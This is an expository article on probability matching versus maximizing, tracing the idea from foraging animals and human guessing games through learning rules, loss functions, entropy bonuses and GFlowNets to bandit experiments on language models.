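Animals that compete for food can also do better by spreading out. Suppose ten birds feed at two patches, one supplying seven pellets a minute and the other three. If all ten share the richer patch equally, each gets 0.7 pellets a minute, and a bird that leaves for the empty patch gets three. With seven birds at the richer patch and three at the other, each gets one pellet a minute and none can gain by moving. The group has matched the food supply, but no bird has to mix its choices, since each could stay in one patch all day.

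*Behavioral Lateralization and Optimal Route Choice in Flying Budgerigars* describes a similar difference between individuals and groups. When a flock flies through a barrier with gaps of different widths, the best policy is roughly for the birds to choose each gap in proportion to its width. Individual birds over-matched and had their own side preferences, but a model of the whole flock predicted a distribution across the gaps close to the matching law.

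When payoffs change over time, an animal that never tries the worse option may not notice when it becomes the better one. After their rats had learned to maximize, Lavan and colleagues swapped the odds on the two spouts. The rats' success rate fell to about 30% at first, and they took longer to return to maximizing than they had taken to learn it. Before the swap, they had also usually tried the poorer spout at the start of each session, a way to check with little loss of reward whether the odds had changed overnight.

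MaBouDi and colleagues argue that matching may be the best strategy for foragers facing unknown or changing rewards. Such foragers need to check their options, which justifies some sampling but not a particular share such as 30%. How much sampling is worthwhile depends on how often the rewards change and how much reward a wrong choice loses. In the two-button guessing game, players don't need to sample because they see every outcome anyway.

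Spreading can also protect a family line from a bad year that affects all its members. Saldana and colleagues describe an account of this kind by Brennan and Lo (2011). Suppose that seven years in ten are dry and the rest are wet. Animals that nest on low ground leave three offspring in a dry year and none in a wet one, while those on high ground do the reverse. Each animal lives for one year. If a share q of a lineage nests on low ground, its numbers multiply by 3q in a dry year and by 3(1 − q) in a wet year. The typical growth per year over a long period is

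(3q)^0.7 × (3(1 − q))^0.3.

This is highest at q = 0.7, which is exact probability matching, and the lineage then grows by about 63% a year. A lineage that always nests on low ground triples in every dry year but dies out in the first wet one, so its chance of lasting ten years is less than 3%. It still has more expected offspring, 2.1 per animal compared with 1.74 for the matching lineage, because the few lineages that escape a wet year become very large.

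This result depends on the whole lineage experiencing the same weather. If each animal's outcome were independent, good and bad outcomes would average out within every year, and always choosing low ground would be best. Exact matching also depends on animals in the wrong place leaving no offspring. If they left one each, the best share on low ground would rise to 90%.

Saldana and colleagues doubt that this account explains human guessing. Laboratory games don't usually include an unlikely choice that could save a whole population. The account also doesn't explain why children and other primates maximize more than adult humans do, or why people maximize more when there are three options.

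### Matching as a by-product of learning patterns

*A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making* (Feher da Silva and Baldo, 2012) tested a different evolutionary account, in which matching is a side effect of being good at learning patterns. The study simulated populations of 100 artificial animals (animats), each controlled by a tiny neural network. Each animat had to predict the next digit in a repeating string of 3 to 729 digits, two-thirds of them ones and the rest zeros. Animats with more correct predictions were more likely to reproduce, and each population evolved for 1,000 generations. The last generation then had to predict the same digits in shuffled order.

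Animats that had evolved with short strings learned to predict them almost perfectly. On the shuffled digits, they still predicted a one about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell to about 56%, as expected from probability matching. Animats that had evolved with strings too long for their networks had settled on always predicting a one. They did the same on the shuffled digits and were right about 67% of the time, so the less capable predictors did better on the random sequence.

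The simulation shows that selection for pattern learning can produce matching without selection for matching itself. It is weaker evidence about how human matching evolved, because each population evolved with a single repeating string and no random sequences. An animat that could recognize randomness and stop looking for a pattern would have had no advantage. Feher da Silva and Baldo also tried to explain why people match while rats, monkeys, pigeons and fish maximize, but Bitterman's experiments show that pigeons and fish maximize only under some procedures.

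Whether matching is an error depends on the task. On random sequences with these odds, an animal that searches for patterns and ends up matching is 11 percentage points less accurate than a maximizer. On sequences with a pattern it can learn, it is 33 points more accurate. It therefore does better overall if more than a quarter of the sequences it meets have such a pattern.

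## Which learning rules lead to matching and which to maximizing?

Learning by copying outcomes leads to matching, while learning by repeating rewarded actions usually leads to maximizing. The 70/30 button game is simple enough that we can work out why by hand.

### Two rules for the button game

Let p be the probability that a learner presses left. After a trial, the learner can move p a fraction α of the way toward 1 or toward 0.

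An outcome-copying learner moves p toward whichever button paid, even if it pressed the other one. If left pays on a share π of trials, p rises by α(1 − p) with probability π and falls by αp with probability 1 − π. The expected change is

απ(1 − p) − α(1 − π)p = α(π − p).

This is positive when p is below π and negative when p is above it, so p settles around π. In the 70/30 game the learner presses left about 70% of the time, which is probability matching.

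A reward-only learner moves p only when its own press pays. It presses left with probability p, and that press pays with probability c₁. It presses right with probability 1 − p, and that press pays with probability c₂. The expected change is

αp(1 − p)c₁ − α(1 − p)pc₂ = αp(1 − p)(c₁ − c₂).

If pressing left is rewarded more often, the expected change in p, the probability of pressing left, is positive for every p between 0 and 1, so p tends to keep rising until the learner always presses left.

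The table follows both learners through five trials with α = 0.1, assuming that they happen to press the same buttons.

| Trial | Button that paid | Button pressed | p, outcome-copying | p, reward-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | Left | Left | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 2 | Left | Right | 0.595 | 0.550 |
| 3 | Right | Left | 0.536 | 0.550 |
| 4 | Left | Left | 0.582 | 0.595 |
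| 5 | Right | Right | 0.524 | 0.536 |

The learners differ only in what they do after a loss. On trials 2 and 3, the outcome-copying learner treats a loss on one button as a win for the other, while the reward-only learner changes nothing. Five trials are too few to show the long-run trend in p, but the formulas show it. At p = 0.9, the expected change in p is −0.02 for the outcome-copying learner, back toward 0.7, and +0.0036 for the reward-only learner. If every step equalled its expected value, the reward-only learner's p would reach 0.9 after about 55 trials and 0.99 after about 115.

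Szlak, Aberg and Paz (2021) derive both results in *Suboptimal and trait-like reinforcement learning strategies correlate with midbrain encoding*. They also point out that repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss is the extreme case of outcome-copying, with α = 1. At smaller values of α, p still fluctuates. For example, with α = 0.1 its standard deviation around 0.7 is about 0.1.

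### How a reward-only learner can pick the wrong favourite

The reward-only formula gives an average, and an unlucky learner can move toward the worse option instead. If the right button pays several times early on, p falls, the learner rarely tries left, and p has few chances to rise again. In *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004) proved that with a constant α there is always some chance of ending up on the worse option for good. In the 70/30 game, starting from p = 0.5, their results imply a chance of at least about 1% when α is 0.5. The chance is at most about 3.6% when α is 0.01, and at most about 0.35% when α is 0.001.

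Slower learning is therefore safer, and some schedules remove the risk. If α is 1/(n + 1) on trial n, the learner is certain to end up on the better button, but it may take a long time. According to *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms* (2015), with some reward probabilities, the basic rule's losses relative to always choosing the better option grow in proportion to the number of trials.

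The case of two equally good buttons matters for language models because many requests have several equally good answers. With a constant α, the learner eventually settles on one button, even though the expected change in p is zero at every p. Chance wins push p up and down until it gets stuck near 0 or 1. Lamberton and colleagues show that the probability of ending on left equals the starting value of p, so a learner that starts with a 60% chance of pressing left ends up always pressing left in 60% of runs and always pressing right in the other 40%. This collapse happens without maximizing and needs no flaw in the reward. Making α shrink fast enough prevents it.

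### People between the two rules

Szlak and colleagues combine the two rules using a single parameter, λ. Their learner takes a full step α after a win but only (1 − λ)α after a loss. At λ = 0 it moves equally far toward whichever outcome occurs, which leads to matching, while at λ = 1 it doesn't update after losses, which leads to maximizing.

The researchers fitted λ to people's choices between pairs of shapes. Each person played nine conditions of 50 trials each. The better shape had a 65%, 75% or 85% chance of the good outcome, which was winning one point, winning three points or avoiding the loss of one. They tested 77 people and left out six whose fitted learning rates were too low for 50 trials to reveal a strategy.

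Where such a learner settles follows from setting its expected change to zero:

λp(1 − p)(2π − 1) + (1 − λ)(π − p) = 0.

At 70/30 odds and λ = 0.5, p settles at about 0.77. According to the paper's appendix, p would instead end at a weighted average of the two extremes, here 0.85, but this doesn't follow from the rule. The table compares the settling points for the average fitted λ with what people did.

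| Chance that the better shape pays | Average λ | Where the rule settles | Choices of the better shape, last 25 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.56 | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| 75% | 0.69 | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| 85% | 0.66 | 93.3% | 92.5% |

On average, people over-matched at all three odds, and the rule describes this well. The fit is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, because λ was estimated from the same choices. It also doesn't rule out the explanation Feher da Silva and colleagues favoured, that people learn which option is better but keep exploring.

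Two further findings support the idea that people really do differ in how they learn from losses. Each person's λ was fairly consistent across the nine conditions (a reliability of 0.80, where 1 is perfect). Sixty of the participants also played in a brain scanner. In those who leaned toward matching, activity in a midbrain region that responds to surprising rewards followed disappointing outcomes more closely than in the others. The groups did not differ in this way for pleasant surprises.

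### The same split in loss functions

Developers usually train a neural network by adjusting it to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. The choice of loss can likewise lead the network to either match or maximize.

Suppose a network gives left a probability q. Log loss charges it −ln q when left pays and −ln(1 − q) when right pays, so the expected charge is

−π ln q − (1 − π) ln(1 − q).

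The slope of this expression is −π/q + (1 − π)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = π. By contrast, a player who presses left with probability q at 70/30 odds makes the fewest errors at q = 1.

| Probability given to left | Expected log loss | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 30.4% |
| 1 | Infinite | 30% |

Under log loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction grows with the model's confidence in it, without limit as that confidence approaches certainty. Every wrong choice adds the same penalty when training only counts errors, so hedging only lowers accuracy.

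The expressions that describe the two learners also describe how training changes a network's score. A network typically computes a score z and converts it to a probability with q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training then moves z in the direction that improves the objective fastest. For log loss, the average move is proportional to π − q, as for the outcome-copying learner. For expected reward, it is proportional to q(1 − q)(c₁ − c₂), as for the reward-only learner.

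Supervised prediction, including the pretraining of language models, therefore tends to produce networks that match the frequencies in their training data, and training on reward tends to produce networks that maximize. If the training data record a player who maximizes by always pressing left, log loss is lowest when the network gives left a probability of 1, so the network copies the maximizer. A program can also maximize with a network that matches, by always choosing the option the network rates as more likely.

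The factor q(1 − q) also makes reward training depend heavily on where it starts. If a network gives the better button a probability of 0.01, the average move is 0.69 units under log loss but about 0.004 under expected reward. Training on reward may therefore take a very long time to learn an answer that the network almost never tries.

### Choosing by estimated reward

Many learners estimate how much reward each option gives, then use those estimates to choose. Always choosing the option with the highest estimate would be maximizing, but a learner that does this from the start may never correct its wrong estimates.

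The simplest remedy is ε-greedy choice, which picks at random on a small share ε of trials and otherwise takes the option with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1 and two buttons, the learner presses the better one 95% of the time once its estimates rank them correctly. This rate is the same at 51/49 odds as at 90/10, so the learner over-matches in both cases, and its choice rate doesn't depend on the odds.

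Softmax choice responds to the size of the difference between estimated rewards. It chooses option a with a probability proportional to e^(Qₐ/T), where Qₐ is the estimated reward and T is a temperature. A language model's sampling temperature works the same way, with the model's scores in place of estimated rewards. At T = 0.47, a softmax learner presses left 70% of the time in the 70/30 game, so it looks like a probability matcher, but only by coincidence. If the odds change to 90/10, the same learner chooses the better button 84% of the time, whereas a matcher would choose it 90% of the time. If instead the odds stay at 70/30 and every reward becomes ten times larger, the learner presses left more than 99.9% of the time, whereas a matcher would stay at 70%.

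### What an entropy bonus does

Softmax choice can also be the goal of training. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, from zero for a constant choice to its highest value for an even split. Suppose a learner maximizes

expected reward + T × entropy.

The optimal policy is then the softmax policy, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/T), where r is each option's reward. Equally good options get equal probabilities, so the bonus removes the random collapse of the reward-only rule, at least in the optimal policy. Replacing the bonus with a KL penalty gives a similar formula, in which each exponential is multiplied by the option's probability under the reference policy.

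With an entropy bonus, the probabilities of choosing actions are proportional to the exponential of the reward. If two actions have rewards of 3 and 1 and T = 1, they are chosen 88% and 12% of the time, while choosing in proportion to reward would give 75% and 25%. Some researchers still call this probability matching. *The Role of Entropy in Guiding a Connection Prover* (2021), on training a theorem-proving program, describes an entropy bonus as a way to choose actions in proportion to expected utility.

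In an ordinary task with known rewards, some constant policy is always at least as good as any mixture, so an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, seems odd. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, looked for problems in which a mixture is optimal. In one of them, a learner searches for a hidden target and can try as often as it likes. If it tries option i with probability qᵢ each time, it needs 1/qᵢ tries on average when the target is there. If it believes the target is at option i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of tries is the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ, which is lowest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. An entropy bonus produces this policy if the reward for each option is ½ ln pᵢ.

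Even in a problem that favours mixing, probability matching may not be the best mixture. If a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.7, the best policy looks left about 60% of the time and takes 1.92 tries on average. Probability matching takes exactly 2 on average, the same as choosing a jar by coin toss. Always looking left never finds the cookie in the 30% of cases where it is in the right jar.

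The result also depends on the searcher not learning from failure. Someone who looks left first, then right, needs only 1.3 tries on average. Eysenbach and Levine give the example of a doctor trying treatments until a patient recovers, but a doctor would normally remember which drugs had already failed.

Their other case is an opponent who can alter the rewards. Two options are worth 2 and 1, and the opponent must add a bonus of −ln s to the first and −ln(1 − s) to the second, choosing s between 0 and 1. A learner that always takes the first option is guaranteed only 2, because the opponent can shrink that option's bonus to zero. The softmax policy, which takes the first option about 73% of the time, guarantees an average of 2.31. The guard varies which server to inspect for the same reason. The proof covers only opponents limited to bonuses of this form, so it doesn't show that an entropy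 bonus protects against every error in a reward.

Eysenbach and Levine suggest that matching is common in nature because creatures that handled uncertainty and adversaries well were more likely to survive. Their mathematics supports this only to a limited extent, because probability matching is not the general solution to either problem.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is also called probability matching, but it ends in maximizing. The learner chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) traces the name "probability matching" to this rule. Psychologists use the same name for matching the probability of an outcome, as *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) notes.

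Suppose a player sees only the result of the button they press and starts with no idea how often either button wins. Before each press, the player draws one plausible win rate for each button from their current beliefs, then presses the button with the higher draw. After one win on left and one loss on right, the probability that left is better is 83%, so the player presses left with that probability. After ten presses of each, with seven wins on left and three on right, that probability is about 96%. After a hundred presses of each with the same win rates, the player presses left almost every time.

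A Thompson sampler that knew the odds from the start would press left on every trial, while a probability matcher would still press right 30% of the time. The sampler varies its choices only because it is uncertain which button is better, and evidence removes that uncertainty. The matcher keeps varying its choices because no amount of evidence settles which button will pay next. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that Thompson sampling, despite its simplicity, achieves optimal regret, meaning that it loses as little reward during learning as theory allows.

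### Sampling in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are trained to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. This is useful to a chemist looking for a drug, who may prefer many promising molecules to repeated copies of the one a computer scores highest.

A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, and its probabilities are like water flowing through branching pipes. Suppose it writes two-letter strings, with rewards of 4 for AA, 2 for AB, 1 for BA and 1 for BB. Each string must receive a flow equal to its reward, so the total flow is 8, with six units passing through the first letter A and two through B. The network writes A first with probability 6/8, then A again with probability 4/6, so it produces AA half the time, which is its share of the total reward. A maximizer would write AA every time. According to *GFlowState* (2026), Bengio and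 colleagues proved in 2021 that this result holds in general: if flow in equals flow out at every step, the network samples finished objects in proportion to reward.

In the button game, with expected rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, sampling in proportion to reward is ordinary probability matching. But when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the ideal sampler never gives a wrong answer and chooses evenly among the correct ones. It therefore earns the maximum reward without collapsing onto a single answer. This makes sampling in proportion to reward attractive for language models, and FlowRL builds on it.

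*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) recasts GFlowNet training as reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, but the reward has to be adjusted for the number of ways to build each object. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a plain entropy bonus spreads probability over the paths to an object. The bonus therefore favours objects with many paths. For example, a builder can assemble a red block and a blue block in two orders, but two identical red blocks in only one. If both pairs earn the same reward, a learner with a plain entropy bonus builds the mixed pair two-thirds of the time, while a GFlowNet is trained to build it half the time.

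The proof applies to a network that has learned its flows perfectly. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) reports that, in practice, training can concentrate on a few high-reward objects that are easy to reach, which is the kind of collapse the method was designed to prevent.

### Learning from covariance

So far each button's odds have been fixed. If choosing an option more often makes it less rewarding, a reward-seeking learner can end up following Herrnstein's matching law.

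Covariance learning strengthens a choice when it goes together with above-average reward. If ⟨r|1⟩ and ⟨r|2⟩ are the average rewards from pressing each button, the covariance between pressing button 1 and being rewarded is

p(1 − p)(⟨r|1⟩ − ⟨r|2⟩).

This is the reward-only formula without α. With fixed odds, it stays positive until the learner always presses the better button. But with refilling feeders, visiting a feeder more often lowers its return per visit, so the learner stops changing when both feeders return the same amount per visit, as the matching law requires.

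Fruit flies appear to learn using a covariance rule, which compares the reward or the odour signal with its recent average. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* (2023), Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues let 18 flies choose repeatedly between two odours in a Y-shaped maze. The reward was a flash of light that activated the flies' sugar-sensing neurons. Once a reward became available, it remained so until the fly collected it. The flies divided their choices between the odours roughly in proportion to the rewards they had received from each. In a model of the fly's learning circuit, only covariance rules produced this behaviour.

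The researchers then bypassed the step at which a fly might make this comparison by directly activating the dopamine neurons that carry the reward signal. Their model predicted that a fly trained this way would not prefer an odour with an 80% chance of reward to one with a 20% chance. Eight such flies showed no significant preference, while six rewarded through their sugar neurons learned to prefer the odour that was rewarded more often. The groups were small, but removing a preference as the model predicted is stronger evidence for the model than a good fit to the flies' choices.

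Sakai and Fukai proved more generally that any learner that tries to maximize reward but ignores how its past choices affect present rewards will settle on the matching law. They illustrated the lost reward with a game in which option 1 is always rewarded if the previous choice was option 2 and never if it was option 1. Option 2 is rewarded 20% of the time after option 1 and 40% of the time after option 2.

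If a learner chooses option 1 with a fixed probability p, option 1 returns 1 − p on average and option 2 returns 0.4 − 0.2p. These returns are equal at p = 0.75, the matching point, where the learner wins 25% of trials. Choosing option 1 a quarter of the time would win 45%, and alternating between the two options would win 60%. In simulations, several standard reward-seeking methods settled at the matching point, including actor-critic learning, which adjusts choices according to whether rewards are better or worse than expected.

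These learners lacked information about their own earlier choices. In a harder version of the task, where the reward depended on the current choice and the two before it, Sakai and Fukai gave an actor-critic learner its last two choices as input. With the same learning rule, it earned as much reward as any strategy could.

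## What do current language models do in such tests?

When a language model can see the odds and makes a single choice, it nearly always picks the more likely option, even if the instructions tell it to mix. When it has to learn the odds from experience, results vary much more. Some models find the best option and stay with it. Others settle on the option that comes first or has the most promising name, or copy the latest outcome. Foster's experiment used models from 2026, but most of the other experiments used models released in 2024 and 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

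### Predicting from a record

In *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, Zaroukian gave a version of the 70/30 game to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in November 2024. Each prompt described 100 coin flips or 100 ball draws from a bag, with one outcome occurring 70 times and the other 30. Half the prompts gave only the totals, and half listed every outcome. The model then had to predict either the next outcome or the next ten. Zaroukian collected 320 replies, each in a fresh conversation.

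When asked for a single prediction, the model named the more common outcome almost every time. When asked for ten, it named that outcome 81% of the time with coins and 84% with balls, which is over-matching. As with groups of people, either average could come from a mix of habits. For example, the coin average would be 81% if 37% of the replies named the common outcome all ten times and the rest named it seven times.

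The wording of the task may explain much of the difference. The prompt asked for the next ten outcomes and didn't offer a reward for each correct prediction, so a plausible-looking sequence was a reasonable answer. In ten flips of a 70/30 coin, the rarer outcome appears at least once 97% of the time. Koehler and James found a similar effect in people, who matched far more often when they predicted one game ten times than when they predicted ten different games.

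When GPT-4o mini had the full list of outcomes, it also usually began by summarizing them wrongly. For example, it counted 62 black balls and 48 white ones in 100 draws, or described the split as roughly equal. Its predictions then favoured the more common outcome more strongly than its summary did. Zaroukian found no clear evidence of either matching or maximizing, which seems right for a small test of one old model.

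Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, ran a clearer test that rewarded each correct guess. They showed five models and 120 people ten boxes, some red and some blue, with a coin hidden in one. The colour split ranged from 6:4 to 9:1. In each round, the player chose a colour and bet between 5% and 95% of their current score on it.

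When they could see the odds and had points at stake, all five models maximized, choosing the more common colour almost every time, whatever the split. People did so less consistently, especially at 6:4. The researchers rotated the order of the options, so a habit of choosing the first one cannot explain the models' success.

Most of the models changed their bets little as the odds improved, whereas people bet more. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of their score at every split. Li and colleagues count a 95% bet as optimal because it maximizes the expected score. At a 6:4 split, that bet multiplies the score by 1.95 with probability 0.6 and by 0.05 with probability 0.4, for an average gain of 19%.

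But losses compound when each bet is a share of the current score. Over many 6:4 rounds, a player who bets 95% would typically lose about 55% of their score per round, while one who bets 20% would gain about 2%. People bet around 25% at these odds. As with the animals that nest on high or low ground, the best policy depends on the aim. The likelier colour is the right choice for both a high average and steady growth, but the largest bet is right only for a high average.

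### Choosing at stated odds

Foster gave six models the told-odds task at nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. In this task, always giving the likelier letter counts as a failure, not as maximizing. The prompt stated the probability of one named letter and assigned the rest to "the other letter".

Three of the models also answered without reasoning, and their results differed. At unequal odds, Gemma 4 gave the likelier letter in all 23,040 replies, across several temperatures. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning favoured whichever letter the prompt named, choosing it 56% of the time even when its stated probability was 1%. At 50/50, all three favoured the named letter. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 chose it 67% of the time, Gemma 4 75% and Nemotron 81%.

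Reasoning made the choices more deterministic. With reasoning, Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the likelier letter every time at unequal odds. GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in all but 46 of 3,840. Nemotron had made 1,450 exceptions when it answered immediately. Reasoning therefore largely replaced its preference for the named letter with a consistent choice of the likelier one.

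Foster scored each model by the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probability of a letter and the share of replies that gave it. A model that split its replies evenly at 50/50 but always gave the likelier letter at other probabilities would have an average error of 15.4 points. The models' average errors with reasoning were between 15.5 and 18.7 points, so always giving the likelier letter accounts for most of their error.

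In another condition, the models could request a random number between 0 and 1 and use it however they chose.

| Model | Average error with reasoning alone | Average error with random numbers available | Error expected from chance under perfect mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
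| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

All six models requested a random number in nearly every decision, and their remaining errors were about as small as chance allows. They could evidently turn a stated probability into a rule, such as choosing J when the number is below 0.25, but they lacked a source of randomness. Raising the temperature made Qwen3.8's immediate answers less extreme, but none of the three models tested this way reliably followed the stated odds at any temperature.

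Showing the models their earlier choices brought the shares closer to the odds but didn't make the choices random. At 50/50, five models chose the named letter between 49% and 55% of the time, but they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. Independent coin tosses would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while coin tosses would produce that split in about 12. At unequal odds, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 used the record to keep their letter counts in line with the odds, while the other four models kept giving the likelier letter almost every time.

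Models give varied answers on some tasks. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) reports that six older models behaved very differently on a coin-flip task, but each gave varied answers when estimating how long a person of a given age would live. But the age in the question kept changing, which may explain some of the variety.

### Favourites that look like learning

In many studies of learning, the model doesn't know the odds and sees only the result of its own choice. Researchers call this kind of game a bandit, after the slot machine, and each option an arm. The model's weights stay fixed during the game, so it can learn only from the record of earlier choices in the prompt.

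In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 choose between two planets, X and Y, in search of gold. Each game lasted 100 trials, and the researchers ran 200 games for each model and setting. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

In one version, both planets paid off 25% of the time. At a temperature of 1, DeepSeek chose each planet 50% of the time on average, but it usually favored one heavily within a game. The standard deviation between games was 45 percentage points, close to the 50 points that would result if it chose only X in half the games and only Y in the other half. People playing a similar game also averaged about 50%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. At a temperature of 0, the three models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of games. A reward-only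 learner with two equally good buttons similarly settles on one.

In the other version, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%. The models almost always tried X first, and at a temperature of 0 they chose it on 95% to 98% of trials. This could reflect maximizing after a short period of learning, but X was the better planet in every one of these games, so a model that chose X regardless of the results would have scored 100%. In many of the equal-odds games, the models ended up choosing Y, which suggests that early losses can move them away from X. Measuring how often they find the better planet after starting on the worse one would require a version in which Y gave rewards more often.

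At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.5 chose X only 65% of the time. This is poor evidence of matching, because the model found gold on only 50 of 100 trials, and choosing X 65% of the time and Y 35% of the time would have yielded about 57. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to malformed replies, which they counted as failures, but they put these at only about 2%, too few to explain the gap.

Wang and colleagues also fitted a learning model. According to the fit, the language models updated slowly but almost always chose whichever option they rated higher. The learning model had no separate term for repeating the previous choice, so a language model that tended to do this could look like a maximizer. The researchers recommend adding such a term in future work.

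A fixed preference for one option may also explain the best result in *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025). Four small models chose between a slot machine that paid 30% of the time and one that paid 65%, in 500 games of 25 rounds. Qwen3-4B chose the better machine 89% of the time, while the other three managed 25% to 38%. The better machine was always number 2, so a model that favoured that number would have scored well without learning which machine paid more.

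Lim and colleagues compare these results with 31.8% for random choice, but a random player chooses the better of two machines 50% of the time. The 31.8% figure is close to the average for games with two, three, four and five machines, so it probably combines them all. Three of the four models scored below 50%, which is worse than chance. With five machines, Qwen3-4B chose the best one only 6.5% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice. Weak learning alone should not put a model below chance, but a tendency to choose a particular number can.

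*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested favourites directly by swapping the names of the options. In one scenario, a model chose repeatedly among three fields with yields of 75, 50 and 25. The fields were named either randomly, such as "f4tjo5", or "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the condition shown below, each field always gave the same yield, so trying each one once was enough to find the best. The score measures lost reward, from 0 for always choosing the best field to 1 for always choosing the worst.

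| Model | Random names | Best field named "Highest" | Worst field named "Highest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Qwen3 and OLMo looked like near-perfect maximizers when the field names were helpful, but they mostly chose the worst field when the names were swapped. Trying a field called "Highest" first is reasonable, but these models rarely went on to check the others. When the names were uninformative, OLMo did little better than random choice, which would score 0.5.

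Gemini scored about 0.15 in all three columns, the same as a standard bandit algorithm that ignores names. But when it had to recommend clothes and the most suitable-sounding item was actually the worst, its score rose from 0.15 with random names to 0.56. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times, but the largest differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

The models also explored much more when the yields were negative (−25, −50 and −75) than when they were positive (75, 50 and 25), although the gaps between the fields were the same. They may treat a positive reward as good enough and a negative one as a sign that something better is available. A model can therefore settle on a mediocre option before finding out whether another has a higher yield.

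### Copying the last outcome

A model can also match probabilities without learning them. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 110 people. Players chose between A and B for 100 trials and saw both options' payoffs after each choice, so they had no need to explore.

The four games separate how often an option pays more from how much it pays on average. The ranges below cover both models and two ways of showing them the record.

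| Payoffs | How often B pays more | Better on average | Models choosing B | People choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pays 0; B pays 1, or −10 in one trial in ten | 90% | A | 74–90% | 71% |
| A pays 0; B pays −1, or 10 in one trial in ten | 10% | B | 14–49% | 28% |
| A pays 6 and B pays 8, or both pay 0, equally often | 50%, otherwise a tie | B | 59–96% | 91% |
| Either A pays 6 or B pays 9, equally often | 50% | B | 50–61% | 65% |

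In the first game, a maximizer would always choose A, because B loses 0.1 points per trial on average. The models mostly chose B, which gave more points than A on nine trials out of ten. In the last game, B was clearly better on average, but most versions of the models chose it only about half the time, which matched how often it gave more points than A.

These shares resemble probability matching, and the trial-by-trial choices suggest that they came from copying the previous outcome. Across the four games, 78% to 91% of the models' choices were for the option that had paid more on the previous trial, compared with 67% of people's. In the last game, when the record was written as an ordinary chat, both models chose that option every time, which is the extreme case of outcome-copying (α = 1).

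The models' average choices were similar to people's, but they came from a different process. After a rare outcome, the models changed their choices for one trial and then returned to their usual preference. People reacted least to the rare outcome three trials after it occurred, and their reaction then gradually grew over roughly the next ten trials. Horowitz and Plonsky attribute these changes in people's reactions to a search for patterns.

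Showing the model the full record in each new prompt sometimes helped. Gemini then chose B on 96% of trials in the third game and 61% in the fourth, and its share of better choices rose steadily during both. Both methods included the information needed to maximize in the prompt, so how a program displays the record can affect whether a model appears to match or maximize. Both models were small, old and limited to one-character replies, so the result may not hold for newer models that reason before choosing.

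### When models learn better than people

Li and colleagues also tested their five models on the Iowa Gambling Task, a learning task, and all five did better than people. Players draw cards from four decks for 80 rounds. Two decks pay well at first but lose money through large penalties, while the other two pay less and come out ahead. The researchers changed the wording and payoffs of this well-known test to make it harder for the models to rely on having read about it.

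The two good decks had the same average return. Over the last ten rounds, people drew from them about equally, but GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini favoured the deck with rarer penalties, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the other. These models avoided the bad decks, so their choices responded to reward, but measuring reward alone would not reveal their preferences between the two good decks.

In *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave several models two bandit games and compared the results with data from people who had played the same games. The first game had two options with fixed average rewards and lasted ten rounds. Models and people performed about equally well, and their total rewards differed by no more than a player would lose through about one bad choice. People did better than the models in the second game, where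 the average rewards changed.

The second game had four options whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds. People lost the least reward. The models chose the option with the best average so far more and more often until around round 50, and only later adjusted to the changes. Reasoning greatly reduced the models' losses, and some models came close to losing as little as people did.

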